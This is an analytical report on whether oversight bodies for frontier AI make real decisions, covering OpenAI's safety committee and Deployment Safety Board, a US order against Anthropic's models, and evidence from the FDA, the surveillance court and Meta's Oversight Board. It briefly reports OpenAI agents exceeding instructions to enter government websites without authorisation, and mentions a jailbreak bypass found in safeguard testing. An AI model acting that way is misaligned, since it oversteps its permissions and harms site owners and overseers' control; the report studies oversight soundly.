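# Do Oversight Bodies for Frontier AI Make Real Decisions?

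## What oversight bodies for frontier AI are, and what makes one substantive

Oversight bodies for frontier AI are the committees, trusts, councils, institutes and agencies that examine the most capable AI models or the companies that build them. Companies set up some of these bodies, and governments set up others. Some can only advise, while a few can delay a product. A body's official powers are a weak guide to how much it affects what companies build and sell.

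Two examples show how much interventions in frontier AI can vary. OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt the release of a system it finds unsafe, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The US government went further the following month. In a letter received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, it ordered Anthropic, a rival company, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers to comply. By 12:25 that night, Kahn (2026)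 had reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). None of these accounts of the order mentions a review panel.

### Frontier models and the points of intervention

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains one. This year's frontier model may be ordinary next year, so anyone who writes a rule has to choose a measurable stand-in for "most capable". President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses skill at hacking. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order has federal agencies build a classified set of tests of advanced cyber capabilities and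 decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under that definition, the world's most capable model in biology could fall outside the order. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot work out for themselves which models are covered.

Someone who wants to slow or stop a model has roughly five chances. The first is during the training run, the long computation that produces the model. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left that judgement to OpenAI itself.

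Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Outsiders see very little of this stage, and company rules for it are looser than those for release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, but only at the more severe "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", wording that leaves the timing to the company.

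Developers then often give a model to selected partners before everyone else. Under the June order, developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before the partners get the model, and to choose the partners together with officials. OpenAI soon did something similar with its GPT-5.6 models. According to the news story *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it delayed the public release at the White House's request and planned to start with a small set of customers whom the government would approve first.

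When most people talk about stopping a model, they mean stopping its public release. OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont reported.

The last chance is to withdraw the model, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall it. Withdrawal is also the most disruptive of the five, because by then customers have built work around the model. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model.

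### The kinds of body

Six kinds of body recur in the oversight of frontier AI. The table lists them roughly from the weakest formal position to the strongest.

| Kind of body | What it may formally do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | Recommend, with no right to a decision | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI |
| Board committee | Question managers and, where its charter allows, hold up a release | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
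| Appointing trust | Choose company directors, without ruling on any model | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Testing institute | Examine models, usually by agreement with the developer, and report what it finds | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Auditor or outside evaluator | Check a developer's safeguards, or its compliance with a law or its own rules | The private organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
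| Licensing authority | Refuse permission to offer a model or service | China's internet regulator, which registers generative AI services |

The middle of the ranking is only approximate. A board committee that can halt a release has more direct power over that release than a testing institute that can only write a report. The institute is more independent because it does not answer to the company's directors, though it may depend on the company for access to its models. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced voluntary agreements on 5 May 2026 under which several developers give CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, access to models before release.

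The boundary of the bottom row is also unclear. In a licensing regime, nobody may offer a model until an authority approves it, and the United States has officially declined to create such a regime. A clause of the June order, reproduced by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back because the White House asked it to, which the text of the order would not have led anyone to expect. De facto licensing means that no law requires approval but developers cannot in practice release without it. One delayed release is thin evidence that the United States has reached that point, and OpenAI believed the arrangement was temporary, according to the same story on GPT-5.6.

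### Formal authority, real authority and ceremonial bodies

Formal authority is the right to decide under a law, charter or contract. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997 and attributed the gap to differences in information. A manager who knows much less about the options than a subordinate will often do best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, if they want roughly the same thing. The subordinate then in effect makes the decision, although the manager keeps the right to refuse.

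OpenAI's 2025 rulebook illustrates the difference between formal and real authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The leaders therefore hold formal authority. If they have no time to read the test results and sign whatever the group recommends, the advisers hold real authority. If the leaders have promised a launch date and the advisers know which recommendation they will accept, the leaders hold both kinds. The rulebook would be the same in either case, so a body's charter or framework can establish only who holds formal authority.

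In Anthropic's account of the June order, the expert testers did not have real authority either. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that removes the protections across the board. The government issued its order anyway. Anthropic believes it did so because of a report of one narrow bypass, but this is partly a guess because the letter gave no specifics. The company also has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor.

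A ceremonial body has a title and holds meetings but does not change decisions. Such a body can last for years, and sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's official structure and how it actually works "decoupling". A committee can be ceremonial even if it has a veto, while an advisory council is not ceremonial if the company regularly takes its advice. An unused veto is weak evidence either way, because engineers who expect a refusal may fix the model before they submit it.

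### Why have such bodies at all

The first reason people give for having oversight bodies is expertise. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether an agent might leak data after reading a malicious web page, is a technical question, and Kolter named both among his committee's concerns. Most of the people who can answer such questions work for the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts from that fact. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The report also describes a dilemma for legislators, who risk locking in useless rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A standing body with technical staff eases the problem somewhat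 because it can judge each model as it comes.

Developers also face financial pressure, because one that holds back a model bears the cost at once while its competitors carry on. The researchers interviewed in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) thought the leading companies were too focused on the race while safety fell behind. By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were also urging caution. A committee without a sales target can in principle say no when managers find it hard to. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety decisions must come before financial ones. The agreements made Kolter's oversight a key condition of the company's new for-profit structure.

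The legitimacy argument concerns who has the right to make such decisions for everyone else. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. The same complaint applies to governments that act alone. The law and policy journal Just Security criticised one-off private directives like the Anthropic order because they leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic protested the order but wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

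Critics of these bodies have two opposing worries. One is that the bodies have no real effect. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that OpenAI's 2025 commitments could be "a really big deal" or could be "words on paper and pretty divorced from anything that actually happens", without claiming to know which. At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, an expert witness, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, assuming the allegation was true for the sake of the answer (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An ineffective body can do more harm than having none. Two attorneys general let OpenAI restructure partly because of its safety committee, so if the committee changes nothing, the public gave up something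 real without getting oversight in return.

The other worry is that oversight could serve large firms or the state too well. Barez wanted outside evaluators but feared companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". An industry analyst told CIO Dive that even voluntary federal review could steer business customers towards vendors with mature governance, though there is no data yet to support this forecast. As for the state, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, reported a general fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory, in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR is a lobbying firm with a business interest in such fears, but the GPT-5.6 episode gave this one some substance within weeks. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati found growing confusion in the industry about what the government wanted to review before release.

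It matters whether an oversight body is closer to being empty or captured, because more power is the natural remedy for an empty body but should not be given to a captured one.

### Five questions to put to any body

1. What may it decide? Halting a release, requesting a delay and giving an opinion are different powers. O'Brien credits OpenAI's committee with the power to halt, while Kolter, in the same article, spoke of the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The stage matters too, since a body that rules only on public release has no say over training or internal use.

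2. What does it get to know, and when? A reviewer who first sees a model shortly before launch can find faults but will struggle to get them fixed. The June order's voluntary preview lasts up to 30 days, and BGR noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90. Access to discussions counts as well: Kolter may observe every meeting of OpenAI's for-profit board, though he is not a member of it.

3. Who appoints it and who pays it? People rarely enjoy overruling those who can replace them. The members of OpenAI's committee are also directors within OpenAI's structure, and Altman himself sat on the committee until 2024.

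4. What staff and time does it have? The testing of Fable 5's safeguards took thousands of hours. Kolter also runs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and a four-person panel without staff has to rely on what the company's employees choose to show it. Calvin made his cautious optimism depend on whether the committee could hire.

5. Which decisions is it known to have changed? This is the hardest to answer from outside. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential, and the figure of two requests came out only when he took the witness stand six months later. A delay that a company announces does not settle the matter either. OpenAI attributed the postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that its own researchers had raised, and Beaumont's report does not mention the committee.

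## How to measure a review body's influence

Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had made two formal requests for delay. That number is hard to interpret because a body's influence is the difference between what a developer does with the body in place and what it would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Any practical measure can only approximate that comparison, and some are much worse than others. Researchers who study drug regulators, company boards, a secret court and a social media company have all faced this problem, and their results help in deciding what to ask of AI bodies.

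### Why a low refusal rate proves little

The share of models that a reviewer refuses is an obvious but unreliable measure of its influence. A reviewer may refuse few models because developers fear it and fix their models first, or because it lacks the power or skill to refuse more.

Suppose developers plan 100 releases in a year, and 20 of the models have a serious flaw. Repairing a flaw costs $10 million, and a refusal costs the developer $50 million in lost time. A strict reviewer catches every flaw, so a developer that knows of a flaw repairs it rather than lose $50 million. Developers find and repair 18 flaws but overlook two, and the reviewer refuses those two models. A lax reviewer catches only one flaw in ten, so the expected loss from submitting a flawed model is $5 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. Developers repair nothing and submit all 20 flawed models, and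 the reviewer refuses two.

| | Strict reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models planned | 20 | 20 |
| Repaired before submission | 18 | 0 |
| Refused | 2 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Flawed models released | 0 | 18 |

An outsider who sees only the approval rate cannot tell these reviewers apart, although one protected the public from 20 flawed models and the other from two. A lower approval rate can also make a reviewer look much tougher without making the public safer. If the strict reviewer kept its standards secret, developers would not know what to repair, and it might refuse all 20 flawed models. Its approval rate would drop to 80%, but the public would be exactly as safe as before.

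Most of the strict reviewer's effect lies in the 18 repairs, which happen before any formal decision. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests for surveillance and searches, offers a rare look at that earlier stage. In an April 2026 letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the government filed 250 final applications involving electronic surveillance in 2025. The court looks like a rubber stamp on those figures, because it approved all 250 and modified the orders in only eight.

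But the court's rules require the government to submit a proposed version of each application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises concerns, the government can rewrite the application or withdraw it, and a withdrawn one never enters the final count. The courts' administrators count the proposed versions instead. According to the same letter, they recorded 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, so it modified or denied at least part of 39% of them. There were only three applications for business records, and the court approved all of them without changes according to the final count but modified all of them according to the administrators' count.

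I would not take the 39% as a reliable measure of the court's influence either. Applications change for many reasons besides the court's questions. A modification might remove a target or just tidy a paragraph, and the totals do not distinguish the two. Government lawyers who know what the judges dislike will also leave it out of the first draft, so some of the court's effect is missing from both counts.

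### A model of who really decides

The surveillance court can send back a draft because somebody there has read it closely. Many overseers lack the time to read that closely. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gives a small mathematical model of the distinction between formal and real authority, with a principal and an agent, such as a board and its managers. In frontier AI oversight, the principal is the overseer and the agent is the developer.

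The overseer has formal authority over which project goes ahead, if any. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical to both sides at the start. For an AI committee, they might be different release plans, such as an immediate launch, a launch with extra safeguards or a trial with a few partners. Each side can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. Each learns either everything or nothing, and the probability of learning everything is E for the overseer and e for the developer. At least one project is so bad for each side that neither would pick blindly.

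If the overseer is informed, it chooses the project it prefers. If only the developer is informed, the developer proposes the project it prefers, and the overseer "rubber-stamps" it for fear of choosing something worse. The developer then has real authority. This happens with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the overseer is informed and e is the probability that the developer is. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

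| | Part-time committee (E = 0.1, e = 0.9) | Well-staffed committee (E = 0.5, e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer chooses for itself: E | 10% | 50% |
| Developer decides: (1−E)e | 81% | 45% |
| Nothing goes ahead: (1−E)(1−e) | 9% | 5% |

Both committees have the same charter and the same right to refuse, but the part-time one agrees to what the developer wants in four cases out of five.

The damage depends on how far the overseer and the developer want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, they favour the same project with probability α. The overseer gains B from its favourite project and nothing from the developer's favourite when the two differ. Its expected gain, before subtracting the cost of its own effort, is EB + (1−E)eαB. If α is 0.9, the part-time committee gets 0.83B and the well-staffed one 0.91B, so the extra staff add little. If α is 0.3, the overseer has good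 reason to distrust the developer, and the figures are 0.34B and 0.64B, so the extra staff add almost four times as much.

The model gives another reason to ignore refusal rates. An overseer overrules a proposal only when it is informed and disagrees, so it overrules a share E(1−α) of the developer's proposals. With α at 0.9, the part-time committee overrules 1% and the well-staffed committee 5%. Both would look passive to an outsider, although the well-staffed committee chooses for itself five times as often.

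The table holds the developer's effort fixed across both committees. In the full model, a developer that expects an informed overseer to step in has less to gain from investigating, so e falls as E rises. If the cost of effort rises with the square of e, and the developer chooses e = 0.9 when E is 0.1, then it will choose e = 0.5 when E is 0.5. The developer then decides in only 25% of cases, and in another 25% neither side knows enough to act. This effect probably applies poorly to AI, because developers study their models closely in order to sell them, whatever a committee does. It could still apply to safety research that a company carries out mainly for its reviewers.

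More worryingly, a developer may have reason to withhold information from an overseer that can overrule it. Suppose the developer can hand over something, such as early test results, that makes the overseer's own investigation easier, so the overseer is informed more often. In the simplest version of the model, the developer gains from this only if α, the probability it assigns to the overseer sharing its preferences, is greater than e. A developer with e = 0.9 would need that probability to be above 0.9, and otherwise does better to withhold the results. A developer that holds the right to decide doesn't face this problem, because a better-informed adviser cannot overrule it. A testing institute that can only report its findings might therefore be shown more than a committee with a veto.

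### Where the assumptions fail

For safety, the model's most doubtful assumption is that an uninformed overseer approves. Aghion and Tirole point out in a note that this follows from the payoffs they chose, under which the overseer never loses by accepting the developer's preferred project. If one of the projects acceptable to the developer would do the overseer real harm, the overseer can refuse to approve anything until the developer discloses evidence that rules out the harmful project. Such an overseer can have a good deal of influence even if it discovers almost nothing itself.

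A rule of "no evidence, no release" works only with what economists call hard information, which the other side can easily check once it has been shown. Evidence about AI models is often harder to check. An outsider with access can rerun a test on dangerous chemistry, but will find it much harder to confirm that the developer's staff tried their best to bring out the dangerous ability. The rule therefore depends on the reviewer's ability to tell strong evidence from a long report.

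Real overseers are also only partly informed. A committee member may understand the cybersecurity results but not the biology results. A reviewer can start work alongside the developer or wait for its report, but Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp them. Urgency and overload have similar effects because they leave overseers less able to investigate. An AI committee that receives its papers a few days before a fixed launch date faces all of these problems.

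Finally, the model covers choices whose right answer nobody knows beforehand. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. Catching a developer that skips a test its own rules require is monitoring. Deciding whether a new AI system's odd behaviour is serious enough to delay a launch is closer to the choices in the model. AI oversight bodies do both, and a body could be good at one but bad at the other.

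### What boards do in the room

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) provides unusually good evidence on how often real overseers simply accept the one option they see. It uses the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. An early digest by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), gives the number of companies as nine, with a year of minutes from each, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009.

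Boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. In this they closely resembled an overseer that waits for an agent's proposal. But they also asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted differently from the chief executive.

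These boards look nearly ceremonial if one counts only disagreements, but fairly busy if one counts active meetings. I find the requests for information the most useful of these figures, because a board that asks questions is trying to raise its own E. Disagreement is rarer and harder to interpret. A sensible chief executive does not propose a plan that the board will reject, and may telephone the chair beforehand to find out, which the minutes will not show. Partly state-owned Israeli companies also differ from an American AI developer, so the method can be reused but the exact percentages should not be.

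### When advisers and decision-makers agree

Researchers usually measure an advisory body's influence by how often the decision-maker follows its advice. The best-studied case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for nonbinding votes on drugs before it decides. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues collected the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and traced what the agency did next. The agency's action matched 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that they could compare with a decision.

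A high rate of agreement can overstate the committees' influence, because some agreement would occur without it. Within a year of the vote, the agency had approved 135 of the 215 new drugs on which a committee reached a majority. An adviser who voted yes every time would have agreed with the agency in 63% of cases, compared with 86% for the committees over the same period.

Daval and colleagues also separated positive votes from negative ones, and the result depends heavily on when one looks.

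| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the agency had gone against 30 votes, and in 22 of them it had not yet approved a drug that the committee supported. By November 2022, excluding eight votes that a later vote replaced, it had gone against 25, and in 20 of these it had approved a drug that the committee opposed. An earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which covered votes from 2008 to 2015 and also used a one-year follow-up, found disagreement in 22% of cases, with the agency more often stricter than the committee. The two sets of findings seem to conflict because their follow-up periods differ.

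An agency may approve a drug years after a negative vote without having ignored its advisers, because new trial results may have arrived in the meantime. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The committees' votes may not have caused all of this difference, since drugs that lose a vote tend to have weaker evidence and the agency might have held them back anyway.

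Small coding choices also affect the measured agreement rate. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts a tied vote as a disagreement. Daval and colleagues left out five ties, and counting them as disagreements would lower their agreement rate from 88% to 86%. That difference is small, but an AI committee may take only a few votes a year, so a single tie could change its rate much more.

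Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement. The committees may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the agency may set up the meetings to get the answer it wants. Only persuasion counts as influence here, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish it from the other two. The wording of the question can also shape the vote. For some cancer drugs, the agency asked whether approval should wait for trial results. The advisers voted to wait on selinexor and olaparib, but the agency approved both before the results came in.

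A decision-maker can also stop consulting a review body. The FDA held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while its rate of agreement stayed roughly level. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and just 6% in 2021. A committee has little influence over drugs it never reviews, even if the agency follows every vote it takes. The agency also seldom went back to a committee before approving a drug that the committee had rejected. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, attributes this to a wish to avoid scrutiny and protect the agency's reputation. That may be right, but Daval and colleagues counted votes and approvals, which are poor evidence of motive.

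### What becomes of the advice

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board whose members include academics and former politicians. The board is a useful example because it has two different powers over the same company. Its rulings on individual posts are binding unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*, 2024). It can only make recommendations about Meta's general rules.

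In September 2026, the Oversight Board could order Meta to remove a faked video of a British local politician, but it could not rewrite the rules that had let Meta keep it up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up, ruling that it contained hate speech against refugees. That month the Board also called Meta's rules on such fakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

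The Board's binding power applies to very few cases. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions. Almost all of its possible effect on ordinary users must therefore come through recommendations. Meta must respond publicly to each one within 60 days, and the Board then tracks what the company does. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* reports 317 recommendations from 2021 to August 2025.

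The headline figure is that Meta has implemented, is working on or reports already doing 74% of the Oversight Board's recommendations, but the rows behind it add up to 243 recommendations, or 77%. Published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of these and partly implemented 47. Another 89 were in progress. For the remaining 47, Meta reported that it had done the work or was already doing it, but published no proof. Meta had declined another 46 recommendations and had omitted or reframed 26, which includes answering a somewhat different request from the one the Board made.

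A strict reader could put the Board's success rate at 19% by counting only recommendations that were fully implemented with public proof. Adding partial implementation brings it to 34%. Meta's own figure is higher. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company announced that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, though agreeing to explore feasibility commits it to very little.

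Meta published a fuller list for the second half of 2025, covering 89 recommendations that it was still tracking or had just finished with. It marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as having no further updates. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "no further updates" to include both advice the company will not follow and advice it considers already covered by existing work, so the label can combine refusals with claims of success. The Board's own categories, set out in *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, separate the two and require published evidence for full credit, which makes them a much better measure of the Board's influence.

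Even a verified change might have happened without the Board. Meta began labelling AI-made images and video in May 2024 after a Board recommendation, but it could have had other reasons to do so. The more convincing examples are narrow. Meta used to remove a great many posts for using the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", about people it had designated as dangerous. It adopted a narrower rule after the Board recommended one. The Board's data staff then compared posts with more than 50,000 views from before and after the change, and found 19.5% more posts a day containing the word. The comparison had no control group, so news events could account for some of the increase. It is still better evidence than a record that Meta implemented a recommendation, because it measures what happened to users.

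Counting recommendations also gives each one the same weight. In January 2025 Meta announced a broad loosening of its content rules and an end to automatic scanning for less severe violations. Meta's Oversight Board rebuked the company in April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the new policy was already in place. If Meta accepted all 17 but kept the main policy, its acceptance rate would rise even though the Board had apparently had little effect on the main decision.

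Recommendations can also go unfulfilled for years. After Brazil's presidential election of October 2022, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well its election work performed and to share the results. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had yet to establish public metrics of that kind. Meta is also testing Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking. The Board wants Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta's decision on such a large question would be better evidence of the Board's influence than another dozen accepted recommendations about the wording of notices.

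The Board has at least made it possible to use numbers in this argument. It has also been open about its limits, and admitted to frustrations in its five-year review, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Few advisory bodies leave such a record, and hardly any of it would exist if Meta could ignore a recommendation without responding.

### Measures that work for AI bodies

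The cleanest measure would come from assigning reviewers to companies at random, as economists have done with pollution auditors in India. There are too few frontier developers for that to be practical, so outsiders have to rely on evidence about individual decisions.

A documented delay is one of the better measures of a review body's influence, provided that the record shows the original launch date, who asked for more time and what changed before release. Without those details, a delay caused by a shortage of computing power can be mistaken for caution. The total number of reviews also matters. If OpenAI's committee asked for a delay in two out of three reviews, it would be a powerful body, but two out of fifty would be hard to interpret.

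Changes to plans are even more informative, because they capture some of the fixes that refusal rates miss. To measure them, a body has to keep the developer's first proposal, as the surveillance court's administrators in effect do. For an AI model, this would mean comparing the safeguards, customers and launch date in the first submission with those in the released version. The comparison should also separate substantial changes from minor edits, which the court's figures don't do.

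Overruled advice is the best evidence of who holds real authority. The outcome of a disagreement between a committee and a chief executive shows who decided that case, whereas either could be the one deciding when they agree. Under OpenAI's rulebook, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, so the rejections could simply be counted. A count of zero would not mean much by itself, since the advisers might be avoiding recommendations that the leaders would reject. A single rejection with the reasons attached would be better evidence than several years of agreement.

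Published replies suit bodies that can only advise. A deadline for replying, like Meta's 60 days, prevents the company from dropping a recommendation without saying so, and it takes very little effort. The adviser, not the company, should judge whether the recommendation was followed, and it should ask for proof. It should also publish how often the company consulted it and on which decisions, because a high agreement rate can hide a fall in consultation. The FDA's committees kept their high agreement rate while the agency asked them about fewer and fewer drugs.

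Secrecy makes all of these measures less reliable, some more than others. Outsiders can see an announced delay, even if they can't see its cause. Companies usually keep first drafts, rejected advice and the total number of reviews private. Informal conversations in which an engineer drops a risky plan because the committee would never accept it also usually stay inside the company, and a good reviewer may have most of its influence there. Testimony and leaks reveal some of this, but they arrive late and over-represent dramatic cases.

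A review body can publish totals even when its subject matter is confidential. The surveillance court handles classified intelligence, yet a 2015 law passed by Congress requires yearly counts of applications granted, modified and denied. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes them online in the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. An AI safety committee could publish the same kind of table without disclosing how any model works. With only a handful of releases a year, readers might guess which model a refusal concerned, and a company could fairly object to that. Reporting several years together could address the objection, but the public would get the figures later.

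## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Deployment Safety Board up to 2023

In spring 2026, testimony from former directors and employees in *Musk v. Altman* made OpenAI's early oversight unusually visible. Elon Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the organisation's nonprofit mission. Much of the testimony concerned two bodies with similar names. The nonprofit's board of directors controlled the whole company and could fire its chief executive. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with its main investor, Microsoft, reviewed new models before release.

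### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a for-profit company to raise money, but kept the nonprofit in charge. By late 2023, Microsoft held a 49 percent stake in the for-profit company, according to *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023), but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI's charter had its directors represent "humanity", as the November 2023 article *Non-profit motives* explained, whereas company directors usually represent financial backers. OpenAI's directors also decided whether the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. A majority of directors could add or remove members, so nobody outside the board could replace it.

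The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The independent members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The three independent members were not a majority, so they could remove Altman only if one of the co-founders voted with them.

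McCauley joined the board in 2018 and was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investors, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local newspaper that covered the trial. But the structure could work only if managers kept the directors informed, and Toner has long maintained that they did not. She told a podcast that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). If so, they had no say in its release, whatever the bylaws allowed.

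### What the Deployment Safety Board reviewed

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) worked much closer to the products than the nonprofit board did. Microsoft (2023) described it in a submission to the British government about three weeks before Altman's dismissal. OpenAI and Microsoft set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or before anyone built it into a product. Staff prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and sometimes from outside evaluators. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, to which it could add filters and other safeguards.

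Microsoft said the DSB had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. The company did not name the members, describe how they reached decisions or explain what happened if they objected. The DSB's approval was evidently meant to come before release, since OpenAI's executives later disagreed about whether one model could be released without it. No law required the review, and both companies that ran it stood to earn money from the models.

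Toner described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

One episode suggests that the DSB did not simply approve everything it reviewed. In winter 2022, Altman told the nonprofit's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The DSB may have rejected the other two enhancements or may not have finished reviewing them.

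### Models that went around it, or nearly did

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft, one of the DSB's two parent companies, had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. The DSB may still have reviewed GPT-4, as Microsoft stated, but a review after deployment is not the pre-release check that Microsoft described. Campbell did not consider that model a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported. Altman also failed to tell the nonprofit's directors about the India test, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), another summary of Hagey's book.

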